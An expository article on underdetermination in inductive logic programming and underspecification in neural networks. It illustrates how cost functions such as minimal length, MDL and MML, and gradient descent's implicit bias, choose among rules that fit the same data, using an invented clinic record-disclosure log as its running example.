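# Underspecification in neural networks and underdetermination in symbolic rule induction

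## Why a set of examples can leave several rules standing

A program that learns from examples receives a finite number of cases with the right answers attached, then must answer cases it has never seen. Usually many different rules agree with every case it received, and those rules can give different answers to the next one. Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence is not enough to settle what to believe. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the textbook example of a shopping bill. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, they did not buy six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) applies the idea to learning in general, where infinitely many patterns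 fit any data and only some of them predict what comes next.

This problem takes different forms in two branches of machine learning. Inductive logic programming (ILP) searches for explicit logical rules that account for the examples. A neural network is a numerical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match the examples. Researchers who work with rules tend to call the problem underdetermination, while those who train networks call it underspecification, meaning that one training procedure can return many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

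### A disclosure rule learned from twenty requests

Suppose a learner must work out when a clinic may disclose a patient's record. Its examples are ten requests that the clinic granted, all made by clinic staff with the patient's consent, and ten that the clinic refused, all made by non-staff without the patient's consent.

Two yes-or-no features allow four possible inputs, and the twenty requests contain only two of them. A function assigns a verdict to each of the four inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. The examples fix two of the verdicts and leave the other two free, so 2² = 4 functions fit them. In the rules below, the arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". The clinic refuses any request that no rule covers.

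| Hypothesis | As rules | Consent, but requester not staff | Staff, but no consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | disclose(R) ← consented(R). | disclose | refuse |
| Staff | disclose(R) ← staff(R). | refuse | disclose |
| Consent and staff | disclose(R) ← consented(R), staff(R). | refuse | refuse |
| Consent or staff | disclose(R) ← consented(R). disclose(R) ← staff(R). | disclose | disclose |

Each row is a hypothesis, a candidate answer to the learning problem. A logic learner's hypothesis is a set of rules, and a network's is the function it computes after training. All four hypotheses are consistent, meaning that each classifies every training example correctly. But they differ greatly in what they allow. The staff rule lets an employee read the record of a patient who never consented, while "consent and staff" prevents a patient from having the record sent to an outside specialist.

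More requests of the same two kinds would not rule out any functions, because they would only repeat inputs already in the log, as eighteen of the twenty do. Adding features increases the number of functions that fit. With *k* yes-or-no features and *m* distinct inputs in the examples, 2 to the power (2ᵏ − *m*) functions fit. If the clinic's log also recorded whether each request was urgent, and the answer was "no" in all twenty cases, 64 functions would fit instead of four. Real access logs also leave out most possible requests. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022), a survey of programs that learn who may use which resource, puts the share that appears at about 10%.

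The clinic example is invented, but researchers do give such problems to logic learners. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) want a customer-service chatbot to learn ethical rules from a trainer's verdicts, because codes of conduct are too abstract to apply directly and experts cannot write a rule for every situation. In one worked case, an answer both exploits the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief. The trainer marks it unethical, and either feature could be the reason. In the next case, the trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the learner adopts a rule that condemns spreading false beliefs. But no case up to that point had spread a false belief without also exploiting emotions, so a rule that condemned only the combination would have fitted the cases equally well.

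The same can happen with neural networks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a training set of bracket strings in which every string either has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nests them properly, or does neither. A model can therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. Their 270 networks were nearly perfect on strings like those in the training set, but differed in how they treated strings with equal numbers of brackets and improper nesting.

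### Why a held-out test cannot choose between them

Engineers usually check a trained model by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on examples that were set aside before training and come from the same source as the training examples. In the clinic's case, each held-out request would again have both a consenting patient and a staff requester, or neither. All four hypotheses would therefore score 100%, however many requests were held out.

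The missing combination may also be possible but rare. Suppose one request in a thousand came from staff without consent. Two hypotheses that disagree only on those requests would differ in accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and a random held-out set of 1,000 requests would have about a 37% chance of containing none of them.

Theoretical guarantees usually cover only new cases from the same distribution as the examples. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) present the standard result that, with enough examples, a learner that returns the shortest predictor consistent with its data will probably have a small error on new cases from that distribution. They add that two predictors can both fit the data and have comparable guarantees but give different outputs outside the distribution, and that the guarantee does not distinguish between them.

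That difference matters under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data. If the clinic connects its system to an insurer whose clients have all signed consent forms, a combination absent from training becomes the normal case, and under two of the four hypotheses the system refuses every request. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes the same problem in image classification. The training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier that uses only the background does as well on them as one that uses the animal, but it would mistake a cow in the desert for a camel.

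Something must still make a learner return one hypothesis rather than another, and this is called inductive bias. Gordon and Desjardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. They widen the term to include every influence on the choice, including consistency. Mitchell's narrower sense is the useful one here because the four remaining hypotheses for the clinic are all consistent with the examples.

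### The two problems stated formally

An ILP problem, as Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define its most common form, starts from three sets: background knowledge *B*, positive examples *E*⁺ and negative examples *E*⁻. Background knowledge is the stock of facts and predicates that the learner may use in its rules. There is also a hypothesis space ℋ, the set of all rule sets the learner may return. The task is to find a hypothesis *H* in ℋ such that

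- *H* together with *B* entails every example in *E*⁺, and
- *H* together with *B* entails no example in *E*⁻.

For the clinic, *B* holds the facts that patients consented and requesters were staff in requests 1 to 10. It holds nothing about requests 11 to 20, because ILP usually treats whatever is not stated or derivable as false. *E*⁺ contains disclose(1) to disclose(10), and *E*⁻ contains disclose(11) to disclose(20). (ILP writers call a hypothesis "complete" if it meets the first condition and keep "consistent" for the second. In the sense used above, a consistent hypothesis meets both.)

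The definition requires only one hypothesis, and any of the four qualifies. To choose among them, a logic learner needs a cost function, which assigns a number to every hypothesis in ℋ. *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules* (Cropper and Cerna, 2025) calls a hypothesis optimal if no other has a lower cost. Several hypotheses can still share the lowest cost.

The training of a network looks different on paper. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a pipeline that takes training data from a distribution *P* and returns a predictor *f* from a class of functions ℱ. It looks for an *f* with low risk,

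R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)],

which is the average penalty ℓ for the gap between the prediction *f*(*X*) and the true label *Y* over cases from *P*. The engineers then confirm the result on held-out data, also from *P*. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar, nearly minimal risk. D'Amour and colleagues write ℱ* for the set of them. Lee and colleagues make "nearly" exact with a tolerance ε: their set contains every *f* in ℱ whose risk is at most ε.

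A network with a single unit can represent all four of the clinic's hypotheses. Each feature is coded as 1 or 0, and the unit discloses the record when *w*₁ × consent + *w*₂ × staff exceeds a threshold *t*. Weights of 1 and 0 with *t* = 0.5 give the consent rule, and swapping the weights gives the staff rule. With both weights at 1, a threshold of 1.5 gives "consent and staff" and a threshold of 0.5 gives "consent or staff". All four settings classify the twenty requests correctly. Which rule training produces depends on the starting weights and the procedure that adjusts them, and neither is part of the task description.

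In both formulations, the ambiguity depends on which candidate rules are considered. If the clinic's programmers had left the staff predicate out of the background knowledge, only the consent rule would have fitted. The problem would have looked settled, but only because of the programmers' choice, since the requests would have provided no more evidence than before. ILP researchers call such restrictions a language bias, and a user can read them in the input file. A network's designers also restrict ℱ when they choose an architecture, but it is seldom possible to list the rules that choice excludes.

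### Neither noise nor misleading data

Noise differs from underdetermination in that it leaves a learner with too few hypotheses that fit the examples, rather than too many. If a clerk had recorded one of the ten refusals as a grant, no function of the two features would fit all twenty requests, and the learner would have to decide which errors to tolerate. Most ILP systems allow for this by relaxing the definition and looking for rules that entail as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026), a guide to one such system, shows how a user can attach a penalty to each doubtful example, which the program incurs if it leaves that example unexplained. More data from the same source tends to reduce the harm from random errors, but it doesn't help with the clinic, where every label was correct.

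A wrong rule can also fit the data better than the right one. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and give an example from skin-cancer screening, where a network learned to rely on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have rested on information absent from the photograph. A model that ignored the ink would score worse on the held-out test than one that used it. The clinic would have the same problem if its staff had regularly obtained records without consent, against its own policy. The log would then fit the staff rule and contradict the consent rule.

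In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a good hypothesis is among the top scorers, but nothing in the pipeline favors it over the others. D'Amour and colleagues trace this to combinations of features that are missing from the training data. They also point out that two models from the same pipeline should show the same defect in use if the data are structurally misleading, but can fail in different ways if the problem is underspecified.

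Their epidemic model isolates the effect because they generated the data from the same equations they then fitted. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. The data are otherwise sound, but they stop too early to determine more than that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 and β = 0.3 with *D* = 10. Under the standard formula for this model, about 5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second.

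It can be hard to tell whether a real case is underspecification or a structural failure. Lee and colleagues give an example of underspecification from a collection of chest X-rays, in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place, so a classifier can learn to spot drains. The example comes from a 2020 study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, which D'Amour and colleagues cite when they describe structural failures. The right description depends on whether the lung alone allows as accurate a diagnosis as the lung and drain together, which one held-out score will not show.

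### Three ways to respond

One response is to choose among the rules with an explicit cost function, usually one that favours short rules, which the user can see and change. D'Asaro runs FastLAS on a small access log in which a manager with high clearance gets in and a staff member with low clearance does not. The program returns a rule about managers. After D'Asaro adds a line that penalises conditions on a person's role, it returns a rule about clearance from the same log. An explicit criterion can still be a poor one. On the clinic's requests, the two one-condition rules tie for shortest, while "consent and staff" appears to meet Cropper and Cerna's definition of a pointless rule, because both conditions exclude the same refused requests. A learner that discards pointless rules would discard the most cautious of the four policies. Muhlstein objects to favouring simplicity at all, because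 which hypothesis counts as simplest depends on the language used to describe it.

Another approach is to rely on the bias that a network already has. Its defenders can point out that large networks often predict well even when they have more parameters than examples, so something other than the examples must influence what they learn. Yang and colleagues largely agree for new cases from the training distribution, where a broad class of functions and a preference for simple ones are enough for good predictions. They argue that outside that distribution, the same preference can select a shortcut over the intended rule.

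Lee and colleagues take a third view, that the training data give insufficient reason to prefer any one of the near-optimal functions, so a learner should keep several. Their method trains a set of predictors to agree on the labelled data and differ on unlabelled cases from the new setting, then obtains labels for a few of the cases where they differ most. For the clinic, those labels would come from whoever sets the policy. A ruling on one staff request without consent would eliminate two of the four hypotheses, and a ruling on one outside request with consent would decide between the other two.

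## Choosing by length: the case for explicit minimisation in logic learners

A logic learner's language bias determines which rules it can write, and its cost function then ranks the possible rule sets. Most recent systems rank them at least partly by size, measured as the total number of literals in the set. A literal is a single statement such as staff(R), and the count includes both the head of each rule (the conclusion before the arrow) and the conditions after it.

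### Which rules the learner can write

Users most often state a language bias through mode declarations, which name the predicates that may appear in a rule and say where. Three would be enough for the clinic:

- modeh(1, disclose(+request))
- modeb(1, consented(+request))
- modeb(1, staff(+request))

The first declaration allows "disclose" as a head, and the other two allow "consented" and "staff" as conditions. The 1 limits each declaration to one use per rule, and the plus sign requires a condition to concern a request that the rule already mentions.

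These declarations permit four rules: one without conditions, two with a single condition and one with both. A rule set can contain any selection of the four, but many selections are equivalent, so they express only six distinct functions. There are sixteen possible functions of two features, and the language excludes the ten in which a patient's consent or a requester's staff status can turn a grant into a refusal. It can still express all four hypotheses that fit the clinic's log. Allowing only one rule would exclude "consent or staff", and allowing only one condition per rule would exclude "consent and staff". A user who imposed both limits would still have to choose between the consent rule and the staff rule.

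Some systems use templates called metarules instead. The template P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B) leaves the predicates blank, and a learner that fills both conditions with "parent" obtains a rule for grandparents. The learner can only use templates that already exist. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with a program that returns the last letter of a word. The general solution is recursive: if a word has more than one letter, its last letter is the last letter of whatever follows the first. Without a recursive template, a learner would need a separate rule for each word length. Yet a very permissive language makes the search intractable, and they call this trade-off one of the major problems that keep ILP from wider use. In favour of tight limits, they also cite a theoretical result that searching a smaller space leads to fewer errors, as long as the right hypothesis is still in it.

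### From one rule at a time to a guaranteed minimum

Early systems such as Progol (1995) and its successor Aleph (2001) used scores to choose each rule but never scored the finished set. Aleph takes a positive example that no rule yet covers and constructs the most specific rule that would account for it. It then searches the generalisations of that rule for the one with the best score, adds it to the set, removes the examples it covers and starts again. The default score is *P* − *N*, the number of positive examples the rule covers minus the number of negative ones. Users can switch to a compression score. A separate survey also called *Inductive Logic Programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) gives this score as *P* − *N* − *L* + 1, where *L* is the number of literals in the rule. On the clinic's log, the consent rule has a compression score of 10 − 0 − 2 + 1 = 9, and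 "consent and staff" scores 8.

This procedure can miss the shortest rule set. Suppose a hospital ward has granted six requests. Requests 1 to 4 were urgent, requests 1, 2 and 5 came from a referring doctor, and requests 3, 4 and 6 came from the pharmacy. None of the refused requests had any of these features. If Aleph starts with request 1, it chooses the rule about urgency because that rule covers four requests and the rule about referring doctors covers only three. It then needs a second rule for request 5 and a third for request 6. The three rules have six literals in total, although the rules about referring doctors and the pharmacy would cover all six requests with four. Aleph would have found this shorter set if it had started with request 5. It chooses the best rule available at each step, but it does not remove the first rule when later rules make it unnecessary.

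Newer systems score complete rule sets. ASPAL, from 2011, writes out every rule that the mode declarations permit and attaches a switch to each. It then uses a solver for answer set programming, a logic language designed for combinatorial search, to find the lowest-scoring combination of switches that covers every positive example and no negative one. Listing every possible rule is feasible only for very small problems, which limits ASPAL. ILASP also uses an answer set solver and guarantees a program with the fewest literals. Metagol counts rules instead of literals, looking for a solution with one rule, then two, and so on. The consent rule, the staff rule and "consent and staff" would all tie at one rule, so even among systems that minimise length, the choice of unit affects which hypotheses remain.

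### How Popper finds a shortest rule set

Popper avoids the list by generating hypotheses as it goes and learning from those that fail. Cropper and Morel (2020) named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. In *Learning programs by learning from failures*, they illustrate it with the problem of finding a word's last letter, using a space of eight hypotheses. The positive examples pair "laura" with *a* and "penelope" with *e*, while the negative examples pair "emma" with *m* and "james" with *e*.

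Popper begins with the hypothesis that the answer is the first letter of the word. This accounts for neither positive example, so it is too specific. Adding conditions could only make it cover less, so Popper discards two longer versions without testing them. Next it tries the second letter. That works for "laura" and "penelope" but gives *m* for "emma", so the hypothesis is too general. Any rule set that includes this rule would make the same mistake, so Popper discards two of those as well. The third attempt reverses the word and takes the first letter of the result. It fits all four examples, and Popper returns it. Three tests have settled seven of the eight hypotheses. In Cropper and Morel's experiments, where two of the spaces held roughly 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ rules, this kind of pruning makes an exhaustive search possible.

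The example also shows that the choice of rule can depend on one negative case. Without "emma", the second-letter rule and the last-letter rule would both fit with three literals each, so a learner could not choose between them by length.

Popper tries small hypotheses first, so it can guarantee that no solution is smaller than the one it finds. This order also helps in practice because, as *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021) points out, smaller programs prune the search space more effectively when they fail. The preference for short rules is thus partly a way to make the search manageable, apart from any belief that short rules are more likely to be true.

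Later versions add a stage that combines small rule sets into large ones. Hocquette and Cropper (2026) describe the full loop in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*. On the ward's log, it would run as follows.

1. Generate. A solver proposes a hypothesis that satisfies all the constraints so far, starting with the smallest. Here it might propose the rule about urgency.
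2. Test. Popper runs the hypothesis on the examples. The urgency rule covers four granted requests and no refused ones, so Popper saves it as promising.
3. Combine. Popper looks for the smallest union of promising hypotheses that covers every positive example. There is none until the rules about doctors and the pharmacy have also passed the test.
4. Constrain. Popper turns the test result into constraints that exclude related hypotheses, and the loop begins again.

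The third step is a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) problem. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy every hard condition while minimising the total penalty for the soft conditions it breaks. Each granted request adds a hard condition that at least one selected rule covers it. Each promising rule adds a soft condition that the solver leaves it out, with a penalty equal to the rule's size. Only the doctor rule covers request 5 and only the pharmacy rule covers request 6, so the solver must select both, for a total penalty of four. Those two rules already cover requests 1 to 4, so adding the urgency rule would raise the penalty by two without covering any more requests. Popper then searches for a solution with three literals or fewer, finds none and returns the four-literal set. Unlike Aleph's result, this set does not depend on which request came first.

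### What the cost functions decide for the clinic

Hocquette and Cropper compare seven cost functions, all built from three quantities. A false positive is a negative example that the hypothesis covers, and a false negative is a positive example that it misses. Writing *fp*(*h*) and *fn*(*h*) for their numbers in the training data, the three most important functions are:

- Error(*h*) = *fp*(*h*) + *fn*(*h*), the number of mistakes.
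- ErrorSize(*h*) = (*fp*(*h*) + *fn*(*h*), size(*h*)), which compares mistakes first and uses size only to break ties.
- MDL(*h*) = *fp*(*h*) + *fn*(*h*) + size(*h*), which adds the two together.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle holds that the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest description of the data. That description consists of the hypothesis, measured here by its number of literals, and whatever the hypothesis gets wrong, measured by the number of mistakes. Hocquette and Cropper acknowledge that other encodings are possible. *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach for logs with wrong labels, where a learner that had to fit the data perfectly would have to write rules for the errors.

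The table applies all three functions to the clinic's twenty requests. It includes the empty hypothesis, which has no rules and so refuses everything.

| Hypothesis | Size | Mistakes (Error) | ErrorSize | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 10 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Consent | 2 | 0 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Staff | 2 | 0 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Consent and staff | 3 | 0 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Consent or staff | 4 | 0 | (0, 4) | 4 |

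All four consistent hypotheses score equally on Error. ErrorSize and MDL also penalise length, which eliminates the two longer hypotheses. The remaining two give opposite answers to every request of the kinds missing from the log, and the eliminated two were intermediate between them.

Popper would still return a single rule. In Hocquette and Cropper's pseudocode, once the system finds a solution of size 2, it lowers the size limit to 1. If the solver proposes the consent rule first, Popper never tests the staff rule, and the user sees one answer with a guarantee that nothing shorter exists. The guarantee is correct, but it does not rule out other answers of the same length. Hocquette and Cropper note that several hypotheses can share the lowest cost. The solver's internal order then introduces an unstated bias by determining which one Popper returns.

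MDL also needs enough examples to justify a rule. With *p* positive examples, the empty hypothesis has a description length of *p*, because it misses them all, while a perfect rule with two literals has a description length of 2. The rule is therefore shorter only if there are more than two positive examples. With two, the lengths are equal, and with one, the shortest hypothesis is to refuse everybody. More generally, a rule set improves on the empty hypothesis only when it covers more positive examples than the sum of its literals and false positives. Hocquette and Cropper report a case from a database of academics and courses at the University of Washington, where the ErrorSize solution has five literals and covers five positive examples and two negative ones. It removes five errors but adds seven to the description length, so an MDL learner rejects it.

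Weighing one literal equally with one mistake is open to question. *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation* (2024) objects that this makes the preferred size of a rule depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose one extra condition would correct 1% of the clinic's decisions. In a log of 100 requests, the condition removes one mistake and adds one literal, so the MDL score stays the same. In a log of 10,000, it removes a hundred mistakes and still adds only one literal. Some dependence on the amount of data is defensible, because a pattern that recurs a hundred times is better supported than one that appears once, and a learner ought to demand less evidence for a short rule than for a long one. This does not show that one literal is worth exactly one mistake. The paper's own system scores only the confidence of the predictions and ignores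 size, so the clinic's four hypotheses would tie again.

### Measuring length in bits

Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, put rules and mistakes on a common scale by deriving both from probabilities. Minimum message length (MML) supposes that a sender must transmit the examples to a receiver. The sender first transmits a hypothesis and then the examples, in a code that takes the hypothesis as given. An ideal code spends −log₂ *P* bits on something with probability *P*, so the total cost is

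C(*h*, *E*) = −log₂ P(*h*) − log₂ P(*E* | *h*).

The first term is small for hypotheses that seemed likely beforehand, and the second is small for hypotheses that make the examples likely.

The worked example uses the numbers 0 to 9, with background knowledge of which are prime, even or odd. The learner is given that an unknown property *f* holds for 2 and 5 but not for 3. The hypothesis, f(X) ← prime(X), wrongly predicts that *f* holds for 3. Because MML needs probabilities, the rule is assigned an estimated reliability of 0.88 for the numbers it covers and 0.86 for those it does not.

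| Part of the message | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The predicate in the rule | "prime" accounts for 4 of 16 background facts | 2.0 |
| The two reliability estimates | a standard code for probabilities | 6.5 |
| How many examples the rule covers | all three, an outcome with probability 0.081 | 3.6 |
| Which examples they are | three of the four primes, so 4 possible choices | 2.0 |
| Their labels | 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.093 | 3.4 |
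| Total | | 17.5 |

The arrangement of conditions and variables adds no bits here, because one condition with one variable can take only one form. The count of 16 facts assumes six even and six odd numbers, but the example lists five of each. With 14 facts, the predicate would take about 1.8 bits. The MDL formula would give this rule a description length of 3, for two literals and one mistake, and the empty hypothesis a description length of 2. Three examples are too few for an MDL learner to learn anything about primes.

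Predicates that hold more often get shorter codes, so on the same count "odd" would take 1.4 bits and "prime" 2. Counting literals cannot express this preference. Sharma and colleagues include this prior because they do not want a learner to draw very specific conclusions from little data. They report that MML predicts better than MDL when examples are few or mostly of one kind.

Such a prior could break the clinic's tie, but perhaps in favour of a rule patients would not want. In the original log, "consented" and "staff" each hold of ten requests, so they take the same number of bits to encode. Suppose the background knowledge also lists thirty undecided requests, all from staff and all without consent. "Staff" then accounts for 40 of 50 facts and takes 0.3 bits, while "consented" accounts for 10 and takes 2.3. If the fifty requests are all the possible examples, the remaining parts of the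 two messages are equal in length, so the staff rule gives the shorter message by two bits. That rule would grant all thirty undecided requests. The clinic has made no new decisions, and the staff rule is preferred only because its condition is more common.

MML also provides less certainty than Popper. Sharma and colleagues find the exact score difficult to optimise, so they either compute it for a large random sample of hypotheses or search for the minimum of an approximation.

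### Changing the criterion

A user who dislikes what a cost function selects can change the function, as D'Asaro did by penalising conditions on a person's role. FastLAS finds an optimal solution for any scoring function the user supplies, provided that the rules are not recursive. For the clinic, giving a staff condition a cost of 2 instead of 1 would break the tie, because the staff rule would then have a total cost of 3 and the consent rule would stay at 2.

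A learner can also minimise something other than length. Cropper and Dumančić describe Metaopt, a version of Metagol that favours programs that run quickly. When the task is to find a repeated element in a list, Metagol returns a program with seven literals that compares each element with all those after it. Metaopt returns one with ten literals that sorts the list and then compares neighbours. The longer program is much faster on long lists because its running time grows in proportion to *n* log *n* instead of *n*².

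A learner can also weight the two kinds of mistake differently. Flügel and Mossakowski (2026), in *HyDI*, changed Popper's MDL cost to size(*h*) + α *fn*(*h*) + β *fp*(*h*) and used it to learn definitions of chemical classes from molecules. They ran each class with false negatives counting triple, with false positives counting triple, and with both counting once. All three settings produced rules for 508 classes. The averages for those classes moved in the expected directions, though by very different amounts.

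| Setting | Precision (share of accepted molecules that belong) | Recall (share of members accepted) |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives count triple | 0.712 | 0.877 |
| Equal weights | 0.731 | 0.814 |
| False positives count triple | 0.734 | 0.667 |

One class consists of steroids with a particular spatial arrangement at position 6. When false negatives counted triple, Popper returned a rule that required a single hydrogen atom at that position but not the arrangement. The rule matched every member of the class, but 40% of the molecules it matched were not members. When false positives counted triple, Popper returned a rule that required the arrangement and included an unnecessary condition about a neighbouring atom. This rule matched only members of the class but missed a third of them.

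These weights would not help the clinic, because all four hypotheses make no mistakes on the log and any multiple of zero is still zero. Only the size term can distinguish between consistent hypotheses, and it can never favour "consent and staff" over the consent rule. "Consent and staff" contains the same literals and one more, so its total is larger whatever positive weights a user puts on individual literals. Cropper and Cerna use the same reasoning to prove that their learner can safely ignore pointless rules, because deleting the redundant condition gives a shorter rule set with no more mistakes, so the original could not have been optimal. Ignoring such rules cut learning times by up to 99%. A clinic that wanted the most cautious policy would need a different kind of criterion, such as the number of possible inputs on which a hypothesis discloses a record. That number is one for "consent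 and staff", two for each of the shorter rules and three for "consent or staff".

Users can also add constraints to the background knowledge. Cropper and Dumančić mention a bank that forbids loans between companies with the same parent. The clinic could forbid disclosure without consent. This constraint alone would have no effect, because the staff rule does not violate it on any request in the log. The user would also have to add an invented request from staff without consent, which requires noticing that the log lacks that combination.

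### How much control this gives

In inductive logic programming (ILP), a user can set a bound on program length, restrict the predicates and choose how to score hypotheses. Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, argue that such options give ILP an advantage over deep learning. They divide inductive bias into limits on the hypothesis space and guidance for the search within it. The designers of a neural network largely control the limits, because they choose the architecture, but they have much less control over which of the remaining functions training will find. Techniques such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, push towards simpler functions, but Leech and colleagues describe neural networks' overall preference for simplicity as poorly understood.

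The argument is stronger for learners that find an optimum than for older ones. Aleph's output depends on both the score and the path the search took, so either could cause a bad result. With Popper, the examples, the language bias and the cost function determine the result up to ties, so people who disagree about a result can look for the reason in those inputs. Researchers can also test a cost function by itself, which Hocquette and Cropper say was difficult when every comparison also depended on a particular search algorithm. Experiments can then test whether shorter rules predict better, but the case for explicit minimisation does not depend on the answer, because the user can replace a criterion that works badly.

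The guarantee assumes that the search finishes. Flügel and Mossakowski limited Popper to 60 seconds per rule, and it produced nothing under any setting for 149 of their 825 most specific classes. Leech and colleagues also point out that the order of the examples can change which consistent hypothesis a system such as Metagol finds first, which is the same kind of hidden choice that decides the clinic's tie in Popper.

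Their more serious caveat is that a heavily customised bias comes close to writing the answer by hand. Doubling the weight of "staff" has the same effect as leaving the predicate out: the user chooses the consent rule instead of learning it from the log. That may be exactly what the clinic wants, since who may read a record is a policy question. In a scientific problem, where the user does not know the answer, customising the bias can exclude the right rule, and it takes expert labour. Leech and colleagues suggest automating the choice of bias. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) does so with a large language model, though this makes the language bias depend on a neural network's preferences, which the user cannot inspect.

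Finally, ILP needs data that already come as symbols, and Leech and colleagues concede that it lags far behind neural networks on almost all tasks. The gap can be small on suitable data. Flügel and Mossakowski replaced a network with learned rules for 314 of 1,808 chemical classes, choosing those where the rules had done at least as well as the network on validation data. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.737 to 0.731. But in their steroid example, the definition of the class depends on whether a group of atoms has the β-configuration, and no predicate in the background knowledge expresses that. The nearest predicates belong to a different labelling scheme, whose labels do not consistently match the β-configuration. Most members of the class in the dataset happen to carry the label R, so Flügel and Mossakowski accept a rule that checks for R as a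 good one. Popper's best rule under any of the cost functions would still rely on a coincidence in the data.

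## Choosing by training: how gradient descent favours slowly varying functions

Unlike the user of a logic learner, an engineer who trains a neural network usually specifies only a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. When several settings of the weights give zero loss, the starting point and the directions in which the examples push the weights determine where training ends.

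### The clinic's log with two weights

Code each feature of a request as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and the verdict as +1 for disclose and −1 for refuse. A linear model computes

*f* = *w*₁ × consent + *w*₂ × staff

and discloses the record if *f* is positive. In the ten granted requests both features are +1, so *f* equals *w*₁ + *w*₂ and ought to be 1. In the ten refused requests both are −1, so *f* equals −(*w*₁ + *w*₂) and ought to be −1. The error has the same size in all twenty. If the loss is half the squared error, it comes to ½(1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂)², and its gradient is

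−(1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂) × (1, 1).

The two components are equal, so every step adds the same amount to both weights. Their sum approaches 1, while their difference never changes.

That difference determines the network's decision on the requests missing from the log. If the patient has consented but the requester is not staff, the inputs are +1 and −1, so the output is *w*₁ − *w*₂. If the requester is staff but the patient has not consented, the output is *w*₂ − *w*₁.

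| Starting weights | Final weights | Consent, but requester not staff | Staff, but no consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4, disclose | −0.4, refuse |
| −0.1 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | −0.4, refuse | 0.4, disclose |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0, undecided | 0, undecided |

Engineers normally start training from small random weights. If both weights come from the same distribution, the model is equally likely to end with the consent rule or the staff rule, no matter how long the log is.

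The model never learns "consent and staff" or "consent or staff", because its outputs on the two missing combinations are always opposite. Adding a constant term does not change this, since outputs of exactly 1 and −1 on the log force the constant to zero. The linear form and the squared loss therefore exclude the same two hypotheses that a preference for short rules excludes, although training includes no explicit preference of that kind.

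### The solution nearest the start

Training that starts from zero ends at weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Of all the weights that fit the log, these have the smallest norm, or distance from zero. Their squares add up to 0.5, compared with 0.58 for weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and 1 for the pure consent rule, which has weights of 1 and 0.

The same holds for any linear model that gradient descent fits to zero squared error. Each step is a combination of the training inputs, so training never moves the weights in a direction that would leave all the training outputs unchanged. The total change in the weights is therefore perpendicular to the set of perfect fits, and training ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights. *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning* (2025) applies this result to a network in which training adjusts only the outer layer. If those weights start at zero,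 training finds the minimum-norm fit.

Training a linear model thus minimises a penalty after all, namely the squared distance from the starting weights. But which rule this favours depends on choices that hardly look like preferences, such as the units of the inputs. Suppose a programmer codes consent as +2 and −2 and leaves staff at +1 and −1. Fitting the log now requires 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, and every step moves the weights along (2, 1). Training from zero ends at weights of 0.4 and 0.2. The output for a consenting patient with an outside requester is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model follows the consent rule. A FastLAS user could get that result by putting a higher penalty on staff conditions, in a line that a colleague could read and question.

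In a full-sized network, the influence of the starting weights depends on the rest of the training recipe. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the scale of the random starting weights. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged. Adam, a method that sets a separate step size for each weight, reduced it to about four percentage points. The gap disappeared with a well-tuned recipe that used larger steps, altered copies of the images and weight decay, which shrinks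 all the weights slightly at every step.

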